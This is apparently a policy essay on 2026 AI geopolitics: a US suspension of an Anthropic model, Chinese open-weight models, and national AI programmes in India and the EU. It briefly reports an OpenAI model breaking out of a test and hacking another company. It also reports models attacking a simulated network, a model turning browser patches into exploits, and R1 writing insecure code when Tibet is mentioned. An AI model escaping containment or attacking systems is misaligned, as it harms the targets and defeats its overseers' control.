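Anthropic's own decisions kept some organisations waiting longer than the government did. Project Glasswing first expanded to other countries about eight weeks after the launch, whereas the export controls lasted 18 days. But a customer that one company turns away can go to a competitor, while the government can give the same order to every American developer.

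### Three readings of the relationship

The Fable 5 case seems to support the view that the state commands the companies. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the government, not companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous. Anthropic complied within hours, even though it thought the order was wrong and had filed for a stock-market listing only days before. Some politicians want to make this power explicit. In July, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

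The government can block AI developers more easily than it can compel them. It could stop a sale in one evening, but by June, pressure from the Department of War had not persuaded Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use.

There is also evidence that companies influence government policy. Anthropic says it worked with officials for ten weeks while they developed the approach in the 2 June order. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, compares that order with a May draft that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners got it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30. That is much closer to what they wanted than to the draft, although companies may not have caused the change, and the limit matters less in a voluntary scheme.

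Amazon's role in the case shows why treating "the companies" as one group is misleading. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but also sells its own AI models. Its warning led the government to act against Anthropic, so if this was corporate influence, it worked against a company Amazon had invested in, whatever Amazon intended.

Mutual dependence explains more of the evidence than either of the other readings. The government wants to use frontier models to protect rural hospitals, local utilities and its own networks, and it needed Anthropic's engineers to repair the filter. A long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes. Anthropic, in turn, needed permission to sell its best product. The government stopped Anthropic's sales within hours, while the damage to the government from losing a developer's help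 would build up over months.

Foreign customers had little protection under any of these readings. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, Anthropic had not promised to fight suspension orders in court. It switched its models off before negotiating, and the lawsuit came from a customer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American developers have a commercial interest in keeping foreign customers because they depend increasingly on revenue from abroad. They add that the June order shows a government can override this interest.

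### Whether 18 days matter

The importance of this case is easy to overstate, because a country does not fall in rank when its hospitals briefly lose a three-day-old product. The controls ended in less than three weeks, Americans also lost Fable 5, and everyone could use older models or other developers' models in the meantime.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The withdrawal lasted 18 days, or about 5 to 10 per cent of that time. If the forecast is right, a country that never got the model would be only six to 12 months behind, provided that another company was willing and allowed to sell it a comparable one.

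But Hirschman's theory is about the ability to stop a trade, which a government can have without using it for long. Before June, foreign customers could think that no American government would switch off a commercial model in allied countries. They now know that it can do so within hours, without publishing its reasons or consulting them. The case is good evidence of hierarchy, because no ally could have done the same to the United States, but weak evidence of entrenchment, which depends on whether allies can find substitutes.

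Woodward and Rogoyski discuss several precedents, including encryption and satellite navigation. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. Downloadable models could spread in the same way, but Fable 5 could not because its users never had a copy.

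The United States also controls GPS. It deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Russia revived its own satellite navigation system, China built one, and so did Europe, despite its long alliance with the United States. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Europe's system, Galileo, did not begin service until 2016, so even a rich group of countries needed many years to build an alternative to GPS.

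Smaller countries gained from this without launching any satellites, because an ordinary phone can now use signals from several systems. The same could happen in AI if enough countries produced good models and sold them freely. It would be harder to sustain, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation signal from ten years ago is still useful. A new supplier would have to keep paying to stay competitive.

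A future cutoff could also last longer. In June, Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. If developers start checking nationality, perhaps to avoid another complete shutdown, the government could cut off foreigners while Americans kept their access. American businesses would then have much less reason to demand a quick end to the controls.

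## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative supply

No government can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. The order to Anthropic would not have affected a British hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own servers in June 2026. Several Chinese companies publish such models, and the best of them are months behind the best American ones. If this continues, most countries could replace much of what they would lose in a cutoff, and a hierarchy of countries based on access to models would be hard to entrench, even if very few companies train them.

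DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, made this possibility widely known in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro has been the leading open-weight model since November.

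### What a download includes

Users of an open-weight model get its parameters, so they can run it privately, adapt it and keep it indefinitely. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting such a model to a national language costs a few million dollars, and that the machines to run models for a government and its critical services cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions. They cite projections that training a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

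Developers of open-weight models usually don't release their training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, a Mozilla report counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with a full account of how its training data was put together. A country can therefore use and change such a model but cannot rebuild it or easily find out what data it was trained on. The country also needs chips, electricity and engineers, and it relies on others for the next version.

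Engineering is an obstacle to putting open models into products. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers in Mozilla's survey used open models, but only 51 per cent had put one into a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. An analyst who worked on the survey blames a lack of mature tools and support more than the quality of the models.

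### The hardware for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and it can answer quickly only if all of them fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot's published file is slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes, probably because it stores some parts of the model more precisely.

The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the parameters alone, assuming 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 and 288 on Nvidia's newer GB300.

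| Storage | Memory needed | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 5.6 TB | 70 | 20 |
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.8 TB | 35 | 10 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |
| Moonshot's published file | 1.56 TB | 20 | 6 |

The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical purchase is three servers, or 24 chips, which cost $720,000 at $30,000 each. For serving many users at once, Mozilla's report lists 64 or more chips, which would cost at least $1.9 million at the same price. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 64 chips need 96 kilowatts, about one ten-thousandth of the power planned for Stargate UAE.

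Most governments could afford that. But a cluster this size would suit a ministry or a university better than a whole population, and cheaper hardware runs only weaker models. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Comparisons that put open models a few months behind use the largest ones, which most people can only rent from a hosting company.

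The chips that run open-weight models still come mainly from Nvidia, and a Brazilian company without an American parent now needs an American licence to buy them. Open weights therefore shift a country's dependence on the United States from models to chips, and a chip cutoff takes much longer to have an effect. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in an evening, but a country that could buy no more chips could keep using its old ones for years.

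### The gap to closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. An open model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Its score was 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

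The gap looks about twice as long in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, so it was six to seven months behind. The leading closed models scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

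Much of this difference may come from measuring the two gaps on different dates. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, nearly three weeks after Epoch AI's cybersecurity result of 16 October. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release. If Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as planned, and no better open model appeared by 16 October, the general gap that day was 176 days (95 + 81), or almost six months.

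The gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of task. In July, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 against a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Small differences in reliability at each step compound over a task this long. If every step were equally hard, a model with a 98.7 per cent success rate per step would complete about 66 per cent of its attempts (0.987³²), while one with a 93.1 per cent rate would complete about 10 per cent.

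But open models do not always lag further behind in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in cybersecurity, so it lagged less in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

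General indexes may also overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that K3 was probably worse in practice than its scores suggested, and guessed that it was six months behind.

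It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in less than a year. This forecast is doubtful because following is usually easier than leading, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. Epoch AI's estimates of the average gap were about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which show no sign of open models catching up.

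A lag of three to eight months makes little difference to a school or a tax office, but it matters more to a bank whose attackers may have a newer model. An older model can still be very capable. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

### Use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how much text each one processes, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of its activity in July 2026, and models from American developers 33 per cent. Chinese models had moved ahead for good around 19 March, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, and free ones made up only about 10 per cent of traffic. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*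 reports that American companies sent around 58 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models.

These figures show that many developers can and do switch, which answers part of the question left open by the June shutdown. But the shutdown did not start the change, because Chinese models had already taken the lead in March.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. It attracts developers who like to compare prices and switch models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. OpenAI never came first on OpenRouter in the year JDN studied, although ChatGPT is one of the most widely used AI products. The count also leaves out models that people run on their own machines, so it probably understates the use of open-weight models.

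Token counts are also a poor measure of value. OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026) reports that Anthropic processed 12 to 13 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but received more than half of what customers spent there. Developers seem to send bulk work to cheap models and pay more for difficult work.

*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5–11 October, and American models 18.97 trillion. Together these make up only 61 per cent of the total. Hardly any other country has popular models, so the national figures probably cover only each country's best-known models.

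### Falling prices and the terms of trade

Prebisch's theory predicts that countries on the periphery will pay more and more for what the centre makes, relative to what they sell. The price of AI has instead fallen sharply. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year.

If a country spends 2 per cent of its import bill on AI and all other prices stay the same, a 13-fold fall in AI prices would lower its import price index from 100 to about 98.2 (98 + 2 ÷ 13). Its terms of trade would rise from 100 to about 101.9. The gain is small because AI is a small part of imports, but Prebisch's theory predicts a loss.

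Open weights help keep prices down. Any company with enough chips can host a published model, so hosts have to compete on price. An OpenRouter employee quoted in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* says Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than American ones. This supports Timcke's doubt that developers can keep prices high.

Epoch AI's estimate, however, tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. A company whose competitors use the newest model may have to buy it too, and the newest model's price has not fallen in the same way. The Decoder reports that American prices per token kept rising in 2026, and DeepSeek raised the prices of its own latest models in August. Importers of frontier models may therefore be paying more each year, even though AI of last year's quality has become much cheaper.

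### Reliance on Chinese developers and chips

Companies decide whether to publish each new model's weights, so a country that plans around one company's releases could find that they stop. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Meta led in open-weight models in July 2024, when its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed models, but it no longer does.

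Chinese developers might stop releasing open weights partly for financial reasons. Outside China, other companies usually host the models and keep the fees, according to OhmyNews. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only revenue brings further investment. Moonshot has told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may ask why it gives away its best product.

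Open models may also depend on the closed ones they compete with. Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot used distillation, training Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude, though he considers this far from the whole explanation for the model's capabilities. If he is right, Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new frontier models could slow developers who train on Claude's answers as well as Anthropic's customers.

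China's government could also forbid the publication of model weights, for instance after somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of models, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on a website to stay open. A stored copy protects against a sudden loss of access but falls further behind the frontier every month.

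China's chip shortage is a longer-term limit. Its developers have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so they have to choose between training new models and serving customers. Publishing the weights lets foreign hosts serve the models on their own chips, but it doesn't help with training, where American developers can try more ideas and build larger models. Mowshowitz attributed many of K3's gains to its size and expected Moonshot to need a long time before it could make such a jump again. But K3.1 Pro came out less than four months later with a smaller lag, so the shortage has not yet stopped Chinese developers from keeping up.

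### Political pressure and censorship

In July 2026, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models alarmed many American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two responses. An association of smaller technology companies, writing on behalf of 179 founders and members, asked officials to regulate dangerous uses of the models rather than their publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials that week. They compete with the Chinese models, so they had a commercial interest in addition to any security concerns.

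The smaller companies distinguished between using a service that a Chinese company operates and running published weights on one's own machines, where the developer normally can't see the data. If a US rule ignored this distinction and allies had to follow it, Washington could cut off American models and also forbid the Chinese replacements.

Chinese open-weight models come with censorship built in. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to reflect official values, and DeepSeek's R1 either gives no answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeats the government's position. Users can partly remove this censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

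Subtler effects are harder to find and remove. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, even if they were irrelevant to the programming. A government without engineers who can test for this has to trust either the developer or whoever claims to have fixed the model.

### China's framework for AI cooperation

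China presents its open models as part of a wider offer to developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. That September, China promised ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In an action plan published the same month, China called for shared open-source models, better digital infrastructure and a larger role for developing countries in setting rules.

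The Chinese framework gives a poor country models it can use without a contract, training for some of its engineers, and a seat in a body that the United States does not lead. The training could be the most valuable, because engineers who learn to run a Chinese model can also run a French or American one. The American exports programme favours countries that can pay and have a competing offer, but a country can download a model without either. The US State Department's draft letter would have made countries choose between the two frameworks, which suggests that American officials took the Chinese one seriously.

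China's offer is weakest on hardware and money. China cannot export leading chips in large numbers while its own developers are short of them, and its plans include few funding amounts or deadlines. A country with no data centre gains little from a free model that needs 24 H100s. It would probably use the model through a foreign host, which could cut off its access, although it could then use the same model through another host. China also gains influence, since local companies that build on its models will want the next versions.

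### American and French open models

Countries that don't want to rely on China have other open models, though of lower quality. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Foreign users who have downloaded it would keep it even if the US government stopped Amazon from publishing a successor. Mistral, a French developer with public support, released the weights of its Large 4 in late October. The model has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. It would fit on a single server with eight H100s, a third of the minimum for Kimi K3. Mistral's models have so far seen little use on OpenRouter, accounting for 0.6 per cent of its volume over the year JDN studied.

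## National AI programmes in India and the European Union

India and the European Union can download Chinese models, but their governments also want their own computing power and models. Both programmes rely on American chips and have had trouble finding customers to use them.

### India's shared chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.14 billion). According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44 per cent of the budget is for computing power, 19 per cent each for models and start-up finance, and 2 per cent for data.

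Indian officials describe dependence in mild terms. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament in August 2026 that the government was "cognizant of the risks" of limited domestic capability in chips, computing and models, and that India's chips come through existing international supply chains. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026), a report on one of his earlier replies, notes that most graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual AI chips, come from a single country.

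The Mission owns few chips itself. Indian companies such as Yotta, Jio Platforms and Tata Communications buy them, and the government pays part of the bill when a start-up, university or public body rents them. The Mission originally planned for 10,000 GPUs, but companies had supplied more than 45,000 by June 2026. The PIB, the government's press office, gives the subsidised price as ₹65 an hour, or about 72 US cents. veda.ng, a personal website that compares the Mission's claims with parliamentary records, points out that this price is for weaker chips. The lowest bids for an H100 were ₹134 to ₹153 an hour.

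Most of these chips are idle. veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that users were running only 7,418, or 22 per cent, of the 33,099 GPUs that companies had committed. A senior official admits in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that demand in India is too low. So the government will probably encourage the companies to rent their chips to customers worldwide.

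Financial Express reports that the Rhodium Group attributes the weak demand to three causes. India's large IT companies prefer global clouds because they have to meet many countries' rules. Few Indian start-ups train models, and they raised only $1.3 billion last year. Most AI products Indians use are foreign and run on foreign clouds. India has modern chips but too few companies that need them, unlike Argentina, where Wolovick's students left because they could not get such chips.

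Low use also helps explain why the Mission has spent so little. By 9 February 2026 it had received ₹4 billion (about $44 million), or 3.9 per cent of its five-year budget. In the next round of bidding, the government plans to pay in advance for five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs. At the example prices an official gave, ₹57 and ₹168 an hour, that would cost between ₹25 billion and ₹74 billion (10,000 GPUs × 43,800 hours × the price), compared with the Mission's total computing budget of ₹45.6 billion. Paying in advance would make the budget easier to spend, but taxpayers would bear the cost of idle chips.

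### Indian models and the February 2026 summit

The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian models, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The best-known developer is Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, which has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Sarvam's technology is meant to support all 22 of India's official languages, and that rural patients can use it to get medical advice through WhatsApp. Domestic models probably help most in uses like this, because frontier models serve many of these people poorly. But Meta, an American company, owns WhatsApp, so it still controls the patients' connection to the service.

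Sarvam reportedly received a 40 per cent subsidy on the rent of 4,096 H100s for six months. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second without interruption, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, only a quarter of the threshold above which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights in early 2025.

In November 2026 Sarvam announced that it would also sell access to other developers' models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Google's Gemma. Aryan (2026) reports in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* that critics objected to a state-supported company selling Chinese models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, replied that AI companies need revenue and that Sarvam was still working towards a model with a trillion parameters. He adds in NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* that open-weight models running in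 India keep data in the country, and that parts of the government use them too.

The government is also investing directly in developers. It put $21 million into Soket AI, about 78 per cent of the company's first funding round, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. Soket's EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters, was one of three models the government presented in November. Another company, ZenteiQ, trained the other two on Google's processors in Google's cloud, although the government calls both models indigenous.

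Some Indian public services also run on American clouds. CoWIN, the system Indians used to book Covid vaccinations, ran on Amazon's. Amazon also supplies chips to the Mission. Krishnan argues that the Mission has never relied on Nvidia alone, since it also offers chips from AMD and Google. Having several suppliers protects users if one raises its prices or runs short, but Joshi notes that American firms supplied all of the Mission's first 38,000 GPUs. A single American export rule could cover all these suppliers.

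India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the summit, the IT minister announced 20,000 more GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA для ускорения развития ИИ*. G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, agreed to build a supercomputer in India with the American chip designer Cerebras. The supercomputer should perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would equal about 8,000 H100s if the figure refers to the 16-bit operations common in training.

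The supercomputer will have Emirati funding and American chips, and its data will stay in India under Indian rules. Joshi considers this a good example of "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts foreign suppliers but spreads the risk among them. The risk may be less spread out than it seems, because if G42 became an American company to keep its easy access to chips, and ran the Indian machine, the United States would have authority over both the chips and their operator.

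### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission describes dependence on foreign technology as a threat to security. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, says in *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (European Commission, 2026) that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology that hospitals and power grids need. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026).

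The EU's most expensive response is a plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are data centres large enough to train advanced models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 600,000 chips across all seven sites would draw 0.9 gigawatts, slightly less than the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE.

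The Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment, of which up to €10 billion would be public money. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its budget from 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. Participating member states must at least match the EU's share.

Like India, the EU will buy computing time instead of paying for the machines. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can be worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If member states only match this, public purchases can cover up to 34 per cent of that cost. For a site that spends €4 billion on computing equipment and €1 billion on everything else, that would be up to €1.36 billion, or about 27 per cent of the total.

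Companies have to find customers for the remaining capacity, and many doubt that they can. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews with bidders who say that very few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They also object to having to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they estimate that 70 per cent of demand is for running them. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

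The EU therefore allows American cloud companies to be major customers of the gigafactories, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Some sites might never open without these customers, but a gigafactory could end up mainly providing more space for Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The chips will probably be American in any case. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware.

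Construction has not begun. The EU once expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025. It then set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids, but moved it to 30 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, calls the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), but says member states asked for it so they could arrange finance and contracts. She had initially expected four or five proposals and received 77.

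The winners of the EU's AI gigafactories call should open their sites within 18 months of selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If the EU chooses the winners by mid-2027, the sites should be running by the end of 2028. Until then, researchers and companies can use the EU's existing supercomputers. The best known, JUPITER in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs.

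### The sovereignty package and Mistral

In June 2026, the Commission proposed a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a wider package. Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026) explains that the proposed cloud law would rate services at four levels of sovereignty. Providers controlled by a company or government outside the EU could not reach the top two levels, which would in effect exclude American companies.

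If public bodies had to use these levels for sensitive work, the United States could no longer access their data or stop their service through an American cloud provider. But the European provider would still need American chips. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the gigafactory tender, which allows American cloud companies to be customers.

France supports Mistral as the main European developer of large models. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and Nvidia both joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on EUV machines, led the round and now owns part of Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was one of two guests who discussed AI with EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *AB'nin yapay zeka için en az 500 milyar avroya ihtiyacı var*.

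After that meeting von der Leyen said that Europe's AI goals would need at least €500 billion in investment. Anews' *EU needs AI investments worth €500bn, von der Leyen says* (2026) reports that the money is needed most for advanced models, chips and other hardware. She wants much of it to come from private investors and promised a proposal on funding, so the figure is an estimate of need, not a budget.

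### The budgets beside Alphabet's spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, or about $550 million a day.

| Programme | Amount in dollars | Time Alphabet takes to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| Money the IndiaAI Mission had received by February 2026 (veda.ng) | $44 million | 2 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission, full five-year budget (ServerNews) | $1.14 billion | 2 days |
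| EU money committed to gigafactories (Open Future) | $1.1 billion | 2 days |
| Planned gigafactory investment, public and private (El Derecho) | $33 billion | 2 months |
| Von der Leyen's estimate of Europe's needs (Anews) | $551 billion | 2 years and 9 months |

The comparison makes the programmes look somewhat smaller than they are. Alphabet's investment also covers its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers, while the public budgets exclude spending by private companies in India and Europe. Engineers cost much less in India than in California. But chips cost about the same everywhere, and neither public budget could buy enough to keep up with a single leading company.

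### Which layers are domestic

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it came out in April, according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's researchers. By August it listed 184, in 67 countries and the EU.

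India has 11 projects, more than any other country. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists it with South Korea, the UK and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes in computing power, models and data. But the number of projects is a poor guide to their size. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and these totals include both money already spent and money only announced.

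CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of all the projects therefore have an American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects that disclose no foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, but these projects may still buy foreign chips.

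| Layer | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American | American, though their makers need ASML's machines |
| Data centres | Indian companies own the Mission's chips; most business computing runs on global clouds | Public supercomputers are European; American cloud companies rent much of the new private capacity |
| Models | Sarvam and others, below the frontier | Mistral, below the frontier |
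| Data and rules | Domestic | Domestic |

Domestic control has grown most at the model layer. About 40 per cent of the model projects in the index now train a model from scratch, and the number of such models has roughly doubled every year. South Korea's SK Telecom led the training of one with 519 billion parameters, on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. But about two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Most other projects adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually Meta's Llama. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma are tied as the second most common choice, so France already supplies other countries' national programmes.

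### Plans to pool resources

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that middle powers develop frontier models together. The plan came from 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several people at Oxford. It relies on the fact that training a model costs the same for one country as for ten, although the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The blueprint projects that a leading training run in 2026 will cost $1.1 billion. If ten countries split that cost equally, each would pay $110 million instead of $1.1 billion.

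The blueprint also relies on shared data and on researchers returning home. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left for California long ago, so it describes potential recruits rather than researchers the partnership already has.

Abecassis and colleagues reject two cheaper options. They argue that closed foreign models can be withdrawn, and that developers might stop publishing open-weight models once governments consider them too dangerous. The June 2026 shutdown supports their worry about closed models. But Chinese developers have kept publishing much more capable open models since the blueprint came out, so waiting for new releases has worked better than Abecassis and colleagues feared.

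The blueprint assumed that five gigafactories would each provide more than 100,000 chips by 2027, but none is likely to open before 2028. It projects that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by then. The €30 billion gigafactory budget could pay for one such cluster, but the EU expects to spread the sites over at least seven member states. If seven states shared the budget equally, each would get about $4.7 billion, less than a quarter of a leading cluster's cost.

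*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), suggests a looser arrangement between the EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. They would do research together, share computing power, and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Countries outside the EU would pay to use Europe's gigafactories and give Europe access to their own facilities in return. ECFR recommends investing in new methods, for example in robotics, because matching American spending on current ones is probably too expensive. It leaves common rules for later, since most of these governments care more about innovation. The club would be easier to start than a joint developer but would do less to produce a frontier model.

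Pooling would make dependence less one-sided. If one country provided the chips, another the electricity and a third the researchers, members would have about equal power to harm one another. They would still be dependent, because the country hosting the machines could later cut off the others' access.

### The Airbus comparison

Abecassis and colleagues cite Airbus as a precedent. France and West Germany set up the aircraft maker in 1970, when American companies dominated the airliner market, and Spain and Britain joined later. Governments lent it much of the money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid the loans from sales. In 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

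Airbus shows that a group of countries can enter an industry with enormous fixed costs without making every part themselves. The first Airbus, the A300, had American engines. Airlines around the world also gained from having a second supplier, even in countries that had paid nothing towards Airbus.

The biggest difference between Airbus and a joint AI developer is time. Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing, but it could recover the cost of developing a design by selling it for decades, and it built A300s until 2007. A frontier model loses its lead within months, so a joint AI developer would need new money for each generation before the last one had paid for itself. Relying on American chips is also riskier than relying on American engines was, because an airline can fly with the same engines for many years.

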